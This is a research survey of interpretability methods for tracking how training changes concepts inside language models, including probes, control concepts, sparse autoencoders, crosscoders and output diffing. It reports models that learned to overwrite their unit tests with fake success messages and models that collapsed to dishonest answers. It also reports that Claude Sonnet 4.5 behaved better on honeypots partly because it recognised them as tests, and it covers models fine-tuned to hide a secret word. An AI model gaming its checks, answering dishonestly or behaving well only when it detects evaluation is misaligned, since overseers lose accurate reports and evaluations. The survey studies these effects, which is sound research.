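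*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) illustrates the same weakness in activations. The experiment was meant to stop a model from acquiring a preference for owls during fine-tuning by limiting movement along a preference direction. Limiting movement along a random direction at right angles to it had little effect, leaving the preference score at 0.130. Limiting movement along the direction of a probe fitted on the same prompts with shuffled animal labels should also have had little effect, but it reduced the score to 0.026. The reduction was therefore not specific to the owl direction.

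A stricter test is to check whether the target concept's change is unusually large compared with the changes in control concepts. The researcher fits probes for perhaps twenty concepts that alignment training was not expected to affect, using the same method, layer and number of examples as for the target. The controls should also be about as easy to separate as the target, because a concept with a small gap between its average activations has a noisier direction, which appears to rotate more.

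In this invented example, a researcher fits an honesty direction before and after alignment training and finds a cosine of 0.83, a rotation of about 34°. Refitting on different examples from the same version gives a cosine of 0.98, so noise cannot explain the change. With no other measurements, the researcher might report that alignment training substantially changed how the model represents honesty. The researcher then measures one minus the cosine for twenty control concepts:

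0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.14, 0.14, 0.15, 0.15, 0.16, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25.

Honesty's value is 0.17, and five controls changed more. Counting honesty itself among the 21 concepts, the share that changed at least as much is

(5 + 1) ÷ (20 + 1) ≈ 0.29.

The honesty direction rotated, but not by an unusual amount compared with the controls. It changed by 0.03 more than the average control, and the controls have a standard deviation of 0.05. This result gives no reason to think that training acted on honesty in particular, but it does not rule out a modest specific effect, which general drift could hide. The rotation may still make a fixed honesty probe less accurate.

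If honesty had changed by 0.30, more than every control, the share would be 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.048. Twenty controls are therefore barely enough to reach the usual 5% level for one target. A study with seven targets that corrects for seven tests would need at least 139 controls. Ready-made concept lists make that many feasible. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses Concept500, a collection with 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Many of its concepts may be narrower than honesty, though, such as terms related to connections in electrical circuits.

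Ordinary drift varies greatly, so the researcher has to measure the baseline in the same training run and layer as the target. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,000 visual concepts as a model learned to answer questions about images through reinforcement learning. One minus the cosine reached only about 0.026 in the last layer and stayed close to zero in earlier ones, so a value of 0.17 would have been very unusual in that run. These directions are plain averages with no contrast subtracted, which tends to keep cosines high.

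Tang and colleagues also trained a second model on mathematics. Most of 18 concepts barely changed, but a few changed sharply. The spread of activations for "minute" around their average direction fell from 0.711 to 0.594. Tang and colleagues describe this pattern as selective sharpening, but they define spread by the furthest example, so one unusual text could account for much of the drop. If changes are this uneven, a study with only a few control concepts could easily miss the large changes and make an ordinary target concept look exceptional.

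Controls can also be too close to the target concept. Refusal would be a poor control for harmfulness, since training may change both for the same reason and the comparison would hide a real effect. Using both distant controls, such as tense, and closer ones, such as rudeness, helps show how widely a change extends.

A researcher can also keep the concept fixed and vary the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs almost every harmful dataset with a control dataset that has the same prompts and format but different responses. Most of the control datasets shifted behaviour by at most 0.090, but one model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275. For alignment training, a researcher could train a second copy of the model on the same prompts with ordinary helpful responses, then subtract its changes from those in the aligned model. Control concepts don't require this extra training run,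 and they are the only option when the developer has released just the finished model and its base version.

### Concept lists from human theory

Researchers who take their list of concepts from an established theory cannot adjust it to suit the results. They can also use it to compare models. Yu and colleagues could show that post-training had opposite effects in Llama and Qwen only because they measured the same five foundations in both. Researchers can also test the theory's predictions about how the concepts should relate to one another.

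Those predictions did poorly. In 12 of the 14 models, Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care, and in 12 Sanctity stood apart from the rest. Loyalty and Authority were close together in all 14, with separations of only 0.06 to 0.27, so results for these two foundations should not count as independent findings. Reblitz-Richardson did not find the theory's two groups either, although that test could not have reached significance because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. The two studies' results differ on Sanctity, which shared a cluster with Care at 10 of 16 layers in Reblitz-Richardson's smaller model. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped activations for moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. A probe can detect a distinction that people find natural even if it is minor in the model.

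Studies can also use the same name for a concept but measure different things. Reblitz-Richardson fitted directions for the same six foundations on two independent sets of texts, and the matching directions had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. One set had five scenarios per foundation, so noise must account for part of the difference. Still, comparing "Care" across studies is risky unless they use the same texts.

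The theory's concepts may also have little to do with what developers train for. Like the emotion list, the five foundations leave out honesty and acceptance of human oversight. The harm categories that Maruyama and Pace used also omit both, although they are closer to the requests that models learn to refuse. Foundations that developers probably did not target can still serve as close controls. If harmlessness training changes Care and Sanctity equally, it is more likely to have changed moral content in general than concern for suffering specifically.

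## Fixed and refitted probes after reinforcement learning

Control concepts help show whether a direction rotated unusually far, but researchers also need to know whether the old probe still works after training. Three 2026 studies of reinforcement learning seem to disagree on this. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that three concept directions hardly moved. *Beyond Fixed Directions* describes a direction that rotated until its average cosine with the original was about 0.45. Bottman and Oblomkov's fixed probe still read the correct answer from models that had stopped giving it.

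All three studies concern GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Training rewarded the models for passing programming tests, solving mathematics problems and giving answers that a program could check. None of this training was meant to shape values, so the results are evidence about probes as instruments and have little direct bearing on alignment training.

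### Three results that seem to conflict

Wu and Tang trained two small instruction-tuned models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems for 200 steps. In one condition, the models could overwrite the function that tested their code, although no prompt suggested it. Both learned to replace the tests with a line that prints a success message. On new problems, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. After training without access to the tests, the rates were 2.5% and 1.9%.

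The three concepts were shortcut (pursuing easy but illegitimate solutions), deception (misleading an evaluator) and evaluation awareness (recognising that someone will check the output). For each concept, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one shortcut pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets, and one speaker plans to close them without fixing anything while the other plans to fix the underlying problem. They computed each direction as the difference of means over 60 pairs, using the last token and layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model. The directions ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. When they refitted the directions after training, every cosine with the original was at least 0.99, an angle of about 8° or less, whether or not the model had been able to cheat.

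The shortcut direction stayed in place, but readings along it rose as cheating spread. These readings separated cheating responses from others with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as verbosity and formality. Deception readings rose only slightly. Evaluation awareness readings rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed almost flat in Llama. A study that probed only deception and evaluation awareness would have found weak signs of the change, even though cheating had come to dominate the models' behaviour.

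Each reading came from a response the model had just written, and more and more of those responses were cheats. This would produce the same rise in the average even if training had not changed how the models represent any given text. Running one fixed set of responses through each model before and after training would distinguish a change in representation from a change in how often the model cheats.

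*Beyond Fixed Directions* compares Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that a third party had trained with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. It uses 200 mathematics problems, labelled as reasoning, and 200 trivia questions, labelled as factual recall, with similar length distributions. The cosine between the two models' directions separating these groups averaged 0.453 across the 28 layers and was lowest near layer 15, at 0.17. Probes refitted to the trained model still had an AUROC of 1.00.

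The probes may have reached that perfect score by separating mathematical from trivia vocabulary, since a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached 0.99. A working language model is unlikely to lose that distinction, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The study did not score the old direction on the new model, so the low cosine doesn't show that the direction had stopped working. After training, the best refitted probe was 99.5% accurate. If its readings were normally distributed, the two groups were about 5.2 standard deviations apart. By the cosine rule for rotations, the old direction would keep 45% of that gap at an average layer, for an AUROC of about 0.95. At the lowest cosine, it would still reach about 0.74 if the groups were equally far apart there.

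Bottman and Oblomkov did score the old probe. Their main experiments used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. They made each underivable problem from a derivable one by changing a single element of one rule, so the answer could not be guessed from the length or the number of facts. The model had to support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that can be derived. But it was also rewarded for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. When this earned more reward on average than attempting the list, the model usually stopped answering honestly and called nearly every problem derivable.

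The probe was a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt at layer 27. It classified a problem as derivable when its reading was above zero, and it was 99% accurate before reinforcement learning. In ten collapsed models, its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but its accuracy with the original cut-off had fallen to between 51% and 73%. Refitted probes were at least 97.5% accurate. Underivable problems had average readings between −18 and −9 in runs that ended honest and between +2 and +13 in collapsed runs, still below the +22 to +27 for derivable problems. The original probe therefore ranked most pairs of derivable and underivable problems correctly but classified many underivable problems as derivable.

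It is less certain whether the probe detects the truth, the answer the model is about to give, or some of both. Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly judged about 99% of the underivable problems, so the two were almost always the same in the model on which the probe was fitted. If the probe partly detects the coming answer, we would expect the move towards "derivable". The remaining gap shows that the activations still carry information about the truth, but not that the model represents the truth separately from a weak leaning towards the right answer. Steering could help test this, but Bottman and Oblomkov used the probe only to read activations.

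### What could explain the difference

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different measurements. Bottman and Oblomkov's result is compatible with a low cosine, because a fixed probe can still work after a large rotation. The cosines of 0.99 and 0.45 are harder to reconcile, since both can come from difference-of-means directions.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* largely rules out the fitting method as an explanation, because the average cosine between the two versions was 0.445 with logistic regression and 0.453 with the difference of means. Scaling remains a possible explanation, since neither study reports cosines corrected for the few very large coordinates that made Tsatsos's raw cosines unstable. Such coordinates could have made Wu and Tang's directions look more stable than they were.

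The cosine varies by layer, but layer choice probably isn't the main reason for Wu and Tang's high cosines. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the cosine was high in the earliest layers, fell to its minimum just past the middle and then partly recovered. Wu and Tang's layer range would correspond to roughly layers 17 to 21 of that paper's Qwen model, soon after the minimum. If layer choice were the main reason, those layers should have been stable too.

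The studies also measured activations at different points in the text, and none tests whether this matters. Wu and Tang measured them at the end of a finished sentence, while the other two studies measured them at the end of a question, just before the model answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers, so it could plausibly change activations most where the answer forms, as post-training did in Laubrock's study. Refitting the shortcut direction at the end of programming prompts would be a simple way to test this.

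The concepts differ in how closely they relate to the training. Wu and Tang avoided programming in their sentences, so they measured the directions on material far from what the models practised. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, some of the mathematics problems came from GSM8K, which also supplied the reward for the trained version. Training may have changed how the model prepares to answer those particular problems. But the study also compared activations for the same prompts without using the labels, and these had changed a great deal too. The change was therefore probably not confined to the difference between reasoning and recall, though the paper acknowledges that it has no control directions to test this.

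Wu and Tang's three concepts all stayed stable, but they overlap, which weakens the evidence that concepts in general stay stable. The example sentences for all three mention tests, evaluators or hidden motives. Wu and Tang used verbosity, formality and code style as controls for the readings, but they don't report the cosine between each control's directions before and after training. The choice of concept can also matter when researchers refit every probe. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work in which general deception probes did much worse after reinforcement learning than a probe for the task's own domain.

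The amount of training is the most likely reason for the very low cosines. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.76 between the two versions, and only 0.49 in the last layer. Tsatsos measured 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation on 800,000 samples, and at least 0.9998 in models trained with reinforcement learning alone. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, layers and tokens, but it is still surprising that GRPO on grade-school mathematics would change a model's activations more than distillation did. *Beyond Fixed Directions* used a public version trained by someone else, with an unknown learning rate and number of steps, so other training may have contributed.

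Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. The same concern applies to Wu and Tang's cosines. Their models' behaviour changed drastically, but Wu and Tang don't report how far activations moved on the concept sentences. If the activations barely moved, the cosines would be high for that reason, and they wouldn't show whether the directions would stay similar after a larger change.

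Following one model through training is a better way to test the effect of the amount of training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) did this with public checkpoints of an OLMo model from reinforcement learning on programming. The prompts assigned a word to each of several names, added distracting text and then asked for the word that belonged to one of the names. A probe fitted before this training identified the correct word 86.4% of the time at first, and its accuracy fell at each successive checkpoint, reaching 71.4% at the end. The accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so the old probe became steadily less suitable for this model as training continued.

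But the same amount of training can have very different effects. Bottman and Oblomkov trained several copies of one model for 100 steps with the same settings, varying only the reward for a valid "underivable" answer. The reward for an unproved "derivable" was always 0.6. When the valid answer earned 0.311, the model collapsed and the fixed probe's accuracy fell to 50.8%. When it earned 2.329, the model stayed honest and the probe's accuracy was 99.2%. The difference here came mostly from what the reward taught the model.

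Learning rates are a poor substitute for measuring how much training changed a model. Wu and Tang's rate was 140 times Bottman and Oblomkov's, yet their directions stayed almost fixed. The effect of a learning rate depends on which weights the researchers train and how often the responses to one prompt earn different rewards, among other things. Studies like these would be easier to compare if researchers directly compared activations on the same texts before and after training.

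### Reading fixed and refitted results together

The table shows what a researcher can conclude from each combination of results. It lists the fixed probe's ranking and its cut-off separately, because the cut-off can fail while the ranking still works. "Works" refers to performance on held-out examples.

| Fixed probe | Refitted probe | What the researcher can say | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, and the old cut-off works | Works | The old probe is still usable on examples like these | Runs that ended honest in Bottman and Oblomkov |
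| Ranks well, but the old cut-off fails | Works | The distinction remains, but the readings have shifted | Collapsed runs in Bottman and Oblomkov |
| Fails | Works | The distinction is still linearly readable, but the old probe misses it | The quarter turn in the two-dimensional example |
| Declines | Declines less | Refitting recovers part of the loss, and the cause of the rest is unknown | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
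| Fails | Fails | These linear probes no longer find the distinction at this layer | None of these studies |
| Works | Fails | The refitting has failed, since a working linear probe exists | None of these studies |
| Not tested | Works | The new model has a readable distinction, but the old probe may or may not detect it | *Beyond Fixed Directions* |

Tsatsos found that fixed and refitted probes both worked in the developers' chat versions of four base models, where the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 34°. The fixed probes' AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027, and refitted probes scored only 0.010 to 0.027 higher than the fixed ones. Chat models' post-training is closer to alignment training than the training in the three GRPO studies is, because it usually includes preference training and safety data. However, Tsatsos gave the chat models plain prompts without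 their usual chat format. Tsatsos also does not claim equivalence, because the test folds share training data, which makes the intervals too narrow.

Tsatsos also tested the fixed probes on harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the default cut-off, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. On the same dataset, their AUROC for separating such requests from toxic ones changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. Refitting would have set a new cut-off and hidden this shift, so researchers should report the fixed readings on the same texts before refitting.

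When both probes lose accuracy, the two drops do not show how much of the loss comes from rotation and how much from lost information. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, the fixed probe lost 15.0 percentage points of accuracy and the refitted probe lost 7.2. The 7.8-point difference may not all come from rotation, because a shift in readings can lower a fixed probe's accuracy without any rotation, as it did in the collapsed logic models. The 7.2 points may not all be lost information either, because the model may have started to represent the pairs in a way that a linear probe classifies less accurately, or moved the information to another layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha accordingly conclude only that the old probe became less compatible with later versions of the model.

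If both probes fail, the researcher should try other layers before concluding that the concept is gone, because probes at one layer could miss information that probes at another detect. In the lowest-scoring collapsed logic model, the fixed probes had an AUROC of 0.916 at layer 27 but 0.990 at layer 25. Bottman and Oblomkov rightly use layer 27 for their main result, because they chose it for its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and picking the best layer afterwards would favour the probe.

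A fixed probe that still works after reinforcement learning is better evidence that training preserved a concept than a refitted probe that works, because the fixed probe cannot adapt to new cues. But it can mislead if two things coincided in the examples used to fit it, such as the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give. Researchers can check for this by fitting the original probe on examples where the two differ, such as problems the starting model gets wrong.

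These results do not justify a general assumption that directions stay fixed, which Sofroniew and colleagues made for the emotion vectors in Claude. Wu and Tang's cosines make the assumption plausible for some concepts and some training, but in the OLMo experiment a probe degraded within a single training run. When both versions of the model are available, refitting the direction and scoring the old probe on labelled examples take few resources compared with the training itself.

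## Comparing models without a list of concepts chosen in advance

To use a fixed or refitted probe, a researcher must first name a concept and collect labelled examples of it. With other methods, the researcher finds whatever changed most and names it afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose emotion concepts Sofroniew and colleagues later probed, reports a comparison of this second kind.

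The researchers compared an early snapshot from post-training with the final model using a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions, called features, from activations without labels. They ran eight sets of text through both: four misalignment tests (synthetic honeypots, blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes), a sycophancy test, questions about the model's opinions, and two controls (generic chat questions and pretraining documents). For each set, they averaged each feature's activation over all tokens and ranked the features by how much this average changed between the snapshot and the final model.

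The feature that increased most on the honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, responds to fake or suspicious content. On the blackmail scenarios, the feature that increased most responds to machine-generated text, the second to AI safety and the Rationalist movement, and the seventh to fictional content. These four features fill 10 of the 40 places in the top-ten lists for the misalignment tests. Anthropic concludes that the model increasingly represented such scenarios as tests. On the honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the increase can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested. Features barely changed on the pretraining documents but changed a great deal on the chat questions, mostly in response to the format of a conversation.

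The researchers used steering to test whether this recognition affects conduct. The final model never misbehaved on 100 honeypot prompts, and more than 80% of the time it remarked on being tested. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Four were the features from the comparison, and the others included contrasts such as fictional versus real scenarios. Suppressing any of them made remarks about testing less common, and suppressing some raised the misconduct rate, to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features reduced the remarks by less and produced no misconduct. Some of the model's good conduct on these prompts therefore seems to depend on recognising them as artificial.

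An honesty probe would not have revealed this change, because recognising a staged scenario is a different concept from honesty. Researchers also usually apply honesty probes to the model's response, while this change was already visible as the model processed the prompt. If honesty readings had risen too, researchers might have attributed the better conduct to better values. A probe for factual truth might have detected part of the change, because the feature for fake content also activates on false statements, but researchers would then have reported a change in truthfulness. An evaluation-awareness probe like Wu and Tang's could have detected the change if researchers had thought to fit one.

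### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, usually much longer than x, in which nearly every entry is zero. In one common design, it keeps only the k largest entries:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, which are the columns of W_dec:

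x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. The limit on active features reflects an assumption, set out in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), that a large dataset spans many concepts but a single sentence contains only a few. Other designs replace the fixed k with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths.

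Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (1.8, 2.4) exactly from the first two directions, with strengths of 1.8 and 2.4, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a strength of 3. The single direction uses fewer features and has a lower L1 penalty (3 compared with 4.2), so both designs favour it. If many texts produce activations along that direction, training encourages the autoencoder to learn it as a feature, even without labels for what those texts have in common.

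Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens its direction makes more likely. For Claude's features, a language model wrote most of the labels, and researchers replaced some by hand.

Autoencoder features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 500 in an autoencoder trained on one version of a model has no connection to feature 500 in one trained separately on another version. Anthropic avoided this problem by training one autoencoder on a single snapshot and reusing it, after checking that it reconstructed activations from other snapshots about as well. Like a fixed probe, it measures change along directions found earlier, so it might have no feature for a concept that acquired its own direction later in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an alternative in which researchers keep training a base model's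 autoencoder in stages. They introduce the new text and the new model separately before combining them, which helps distinguish their effects.

### One dictionary across reinforcement learning

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activations pooled from every stage of training, so a concept that appeared late could still get a feature. They call the method Fixed-SAE Track. In the main experiment, they followed a small instruction-tuned Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Like the GRPO experiments with probes, this experiment tests the method on training other than alignment training.

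The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once. For each feature, the researchers subtracted its average activation at the start from its average at the end. Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the start of a new step, the edges of mathematical notation, and paragraph breaks, which few researchers would have listed as a concept to probe. Features for the people, objects and units in the problems weakened.

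To test whether these features matter, Du, Tang and colleagues added the strengthened directions to the starting model's activations. The reward had required a correct answer inside a particular marker, so they scored correctness and format separately:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
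| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The abstract puts the share of the performance gain recovered by steering at around 80%. The table gives a different figure for answers that are correct and in the required format:

(19.2 − 5.0) ÷ (17.5 − 5.0) ≈ 1.14, or 114%.

The published intervals fit a test of 120 problems, so the steered and trained models differ by only two answers, 23 and 21. The comparison also uses the best of four steering strengths, which favours steering. By either figure, steering recovered most of the gain, but the gain was mostly in formatting. When correct answers in any format are counted, reinforcement learning raised the total only from 33 to 37.

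Steering was much less successful with reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues identified a set of arithmetic features whose removal from the trained model lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing these features to be active in the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added in that comparison. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on activity the model sustains while it writes, which a constant vector cannot reproduce. Another 2,000 steps of training raised the share of correct answers, in any format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that reinforcement learning adds little beyond what steering can.

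The dictionary also left 52% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the start and 54% at the end. A change confined to the unexplained variance would not appear in any feature, so no ranking of the features would reveal it.

### Crosscoders and features that seem to belong to one model

Researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare two models with a single dictionary. Each feature has one strength for a given text, fⱼ(x), but a separate direction in each model:

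base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(base) + an offset

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat) + an offset.

If a feature helps rebuild only the chat model's activations, its direction in the base model should shrink to length zero. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) ÷ the larger length).

A value near 1 marks a feature as chat-only, a value near 0.5 as shared, and a value near 0 as base-only. Features in the first crosscoders seemed to fall neatly into these groups, and researchers suggested that the chat-only features were concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

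*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of these features were artefacts of the L1 penalty. The penalty for each feature is its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, which can lead the crosscoder to misclassify a shared concept in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the crosscoder chooses the contribution p in each model that minimises

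(true contribution − p)² + p.

The minimum is half a unit below the true contribution, which gives 1.5 for the chat model. For the base model it would be −0.1, so p stops at zero. The concept then appears in the crosscoder as chat-only, although it is present in the base model at a fifth of its strength in the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling, which happens because the penalty adds up lengths. A shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 units to the penalty when its strength is 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that activate together also add 2 units. Since the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder may split one concept into two features.

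Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. They find the multiple of a chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. In the shrinkage example, the result is (0.4 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.2. A value near 0 supports the chat-only label, and a value near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models.

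They applied the check to Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of texts and does not penalise the lengths of the features' directions. Without that penalty, nothing pushes a weak base-model direction to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also uses two of the limited active places, while a shared feature uses only one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

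The surviving features are informative about chat training. One responds to personal questions, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false information from the user, requests for harmful instructions, or stereotypes. About 40% activate mainly on the tokens that mark the start and end of each conversation turn.

BatchTopK corrects the labels, but the dictionary is still incomplete. To measure how much of the difference between the models the features capture, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With either kind of crosscoder, this closed 59% of the gap in next-token predictions over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens examined. The part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly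 more of the gap over full responses. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that the model learned during chat training from an old one that now activates in new situations, so a "chat-only" feature was not necessarily created by post-training.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error and match concepts that differ. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a version built to compare models with different architectures, with separate sections for shared features and for those exclusive to each model. This version found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and suppressing it let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature appeared in all five repeats of the comparison. But a single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, and possibly only a small fraction matter for safety, so researchers have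 to judge which ones to examine.

### The Assistant Axis as a middle course

Researchers can also sample many concepts and then compute the main direction along which they differ. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for the characters a language model can play. They worked with Claude to list 275 roles, from consultant and engineer to ghost and hive mind, and had three chat models answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. Another model removed answers that did not fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over each role's remaining responses and computed the principal components of these averages.

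The first component is nearly the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts lie towards one end, and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The models' default assistant is almost at the consultants' end, but it is far from the extremes of the next nine components. Lu and colleagues found this without having to define what makes a character assistant-like. Because of this result, they defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles.

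When prompts assigned the models a harmful persona, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, and steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced this considerably. However, the axis doesn't measure goodness. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. A study that tracked only this axis could miss a change from one to the other.

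To test whether post-training created the axis, Lu and colleagues took role-play responses written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B and ran them through the base version. The two versions' principal components were nearly identical. This suggests that the axis existed before post-training, but the evidence is limited because both versions read the same text, and vocabulary alone could separate roles such as ghost and consultant.

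Steering provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and added it to the Gemma base model and a Llama base model while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described therapists and consultants more often, and spiritual purposes less often. So the direction already had a related effect before post-training. They conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI. They don't test how far the axis rotated.

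The list of roles still matters, because a principal component describes variation within the sample. With hundreds of professions and no ghosts or bards, the first component might have separated technical from caring work. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the procedure with 240 traits. The main component again ran from traits expected of an assistant, such as "methodical" and "calm", to traits such as "flippant" and "bitter". This makes it less likely that the axis depends on the particular roles, but both lists describe characters, so neither would reveal a change in, say, how the model represents a user's identity.

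### How choices return without a list

Methods without a concept list still depend on choices, though these are often harder to see than a list of seven probes. The most obvious is which text to compare the models on. In the Claude comparison, features for fake content stood out on the misalignment tests but not on the two controls, so finding them depended on someone suspecting that misalignment tests were a good place to look.

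The ranking rule also affects which features come out on top. Suppose a deception feature strengthens by 5 on one token in 1,000, while a formatting feature strengthens by 0.1 on one token in ten. Averaged over all tokens, the changes are 0.005 and 0.01, so formatting ranks higher. If researchers instead ranked features by their largest increase on any token, deception would rank higher.

The ranking can include only directions that are in the dictionary. Du, Tang and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same activations and compared the directions that had strengthened most. When two designs both allowed few active features, their matched directions had cosines of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random ones. Matches between these designs and the two L1 designs, which left thousands of features active, were close to random. All five showed the same general pattern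 of more formatting and less content, but a claim that training strengthened one particular feature may not hold with a different dictionary.

Researchers also decide which results to interpret. The feature numbers in the Claude comparison go above one million, so the dictionary probably has at least that many features, but each published list contains ten. The top feature for the financial crimes scenarios responds to sexual role-play, which also appears in the lists for blackmail and research sabotage, but this feature is not among the four that Anthropic chose to discuss. The lists also include features for code and for the punctuation of data files. Choosing the four that suggest the model recognized a test was reasonable, and the steering experiment supports that choice, but a researcher with another theory could have investigated different features.

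A concept missing from the results is no better tested than one left off a list of probes. The dictionary may have no feature for it, the texts may not have activated its feature, or that feature may have ranked just below the cutoff.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to avoid a fixed dictionary. They used a language model trained to describe an activation in words so that a second model can accurately rebuild the activation from the description. The researchers subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and had the first model describe the difference. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models tested. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, where the choice of prompt cannot affect the result. But the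 method uses activations from only one layer, and it has not yet matched the best alternatives at detecting emergent misalignment.

### Whether a comparison of outputs does as well

To find unexpected changes, it may be enough to have a language model compare the two versions' responses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In one method, a language model described the differences between each pair of responses, and the researchers grouped and summarised them. In the other, a sparse autoencoder found features that were more common in one model's responses. The two methods' hypotheses about how the models differed were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts.

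The sparse autoencoder belonged to a separate model that processed the finished responses, so the experiment compared two ways of analysing outputs. It shows that using a sparse autoencoder needs a good reason, because it takes more resources, but it does not show that outputs are as informative as the compared models' own activations. Both methods detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

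Neither method detected the hidden assumption in a model fine-tuned to treat every user as female. Few of the prompts could have brought out this assumption, and the responses almost never showed it. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that comparing outputs can't reveal a difference that the outputs don't show. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption, but they did not test this.

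Comparing outputs would probably also have revealed the main change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the final model often said it was being tested. Comparing features provided further evidence from the prompts alone, as well as directions to use in the steering experiment.

Output probabilities can reveal more than the text of a response. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor by sampling tokens from the scores

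new model's scores + α × (new model's scores − old model's scores).

With α = 1, the amplified model sometimes recognised a test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned. It was also blunter with users who were wrong, which suggests that too much training against sycophancy could make a model rude.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran both models on ordinary web text, subtracted the original model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, and counted which tokens most often had the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. When the researchers tested models with deliberately implanted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases, so a search without a concept list can miss most deliberate changes. Switching to multilingual text revealed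 behaviours that the original text had not.

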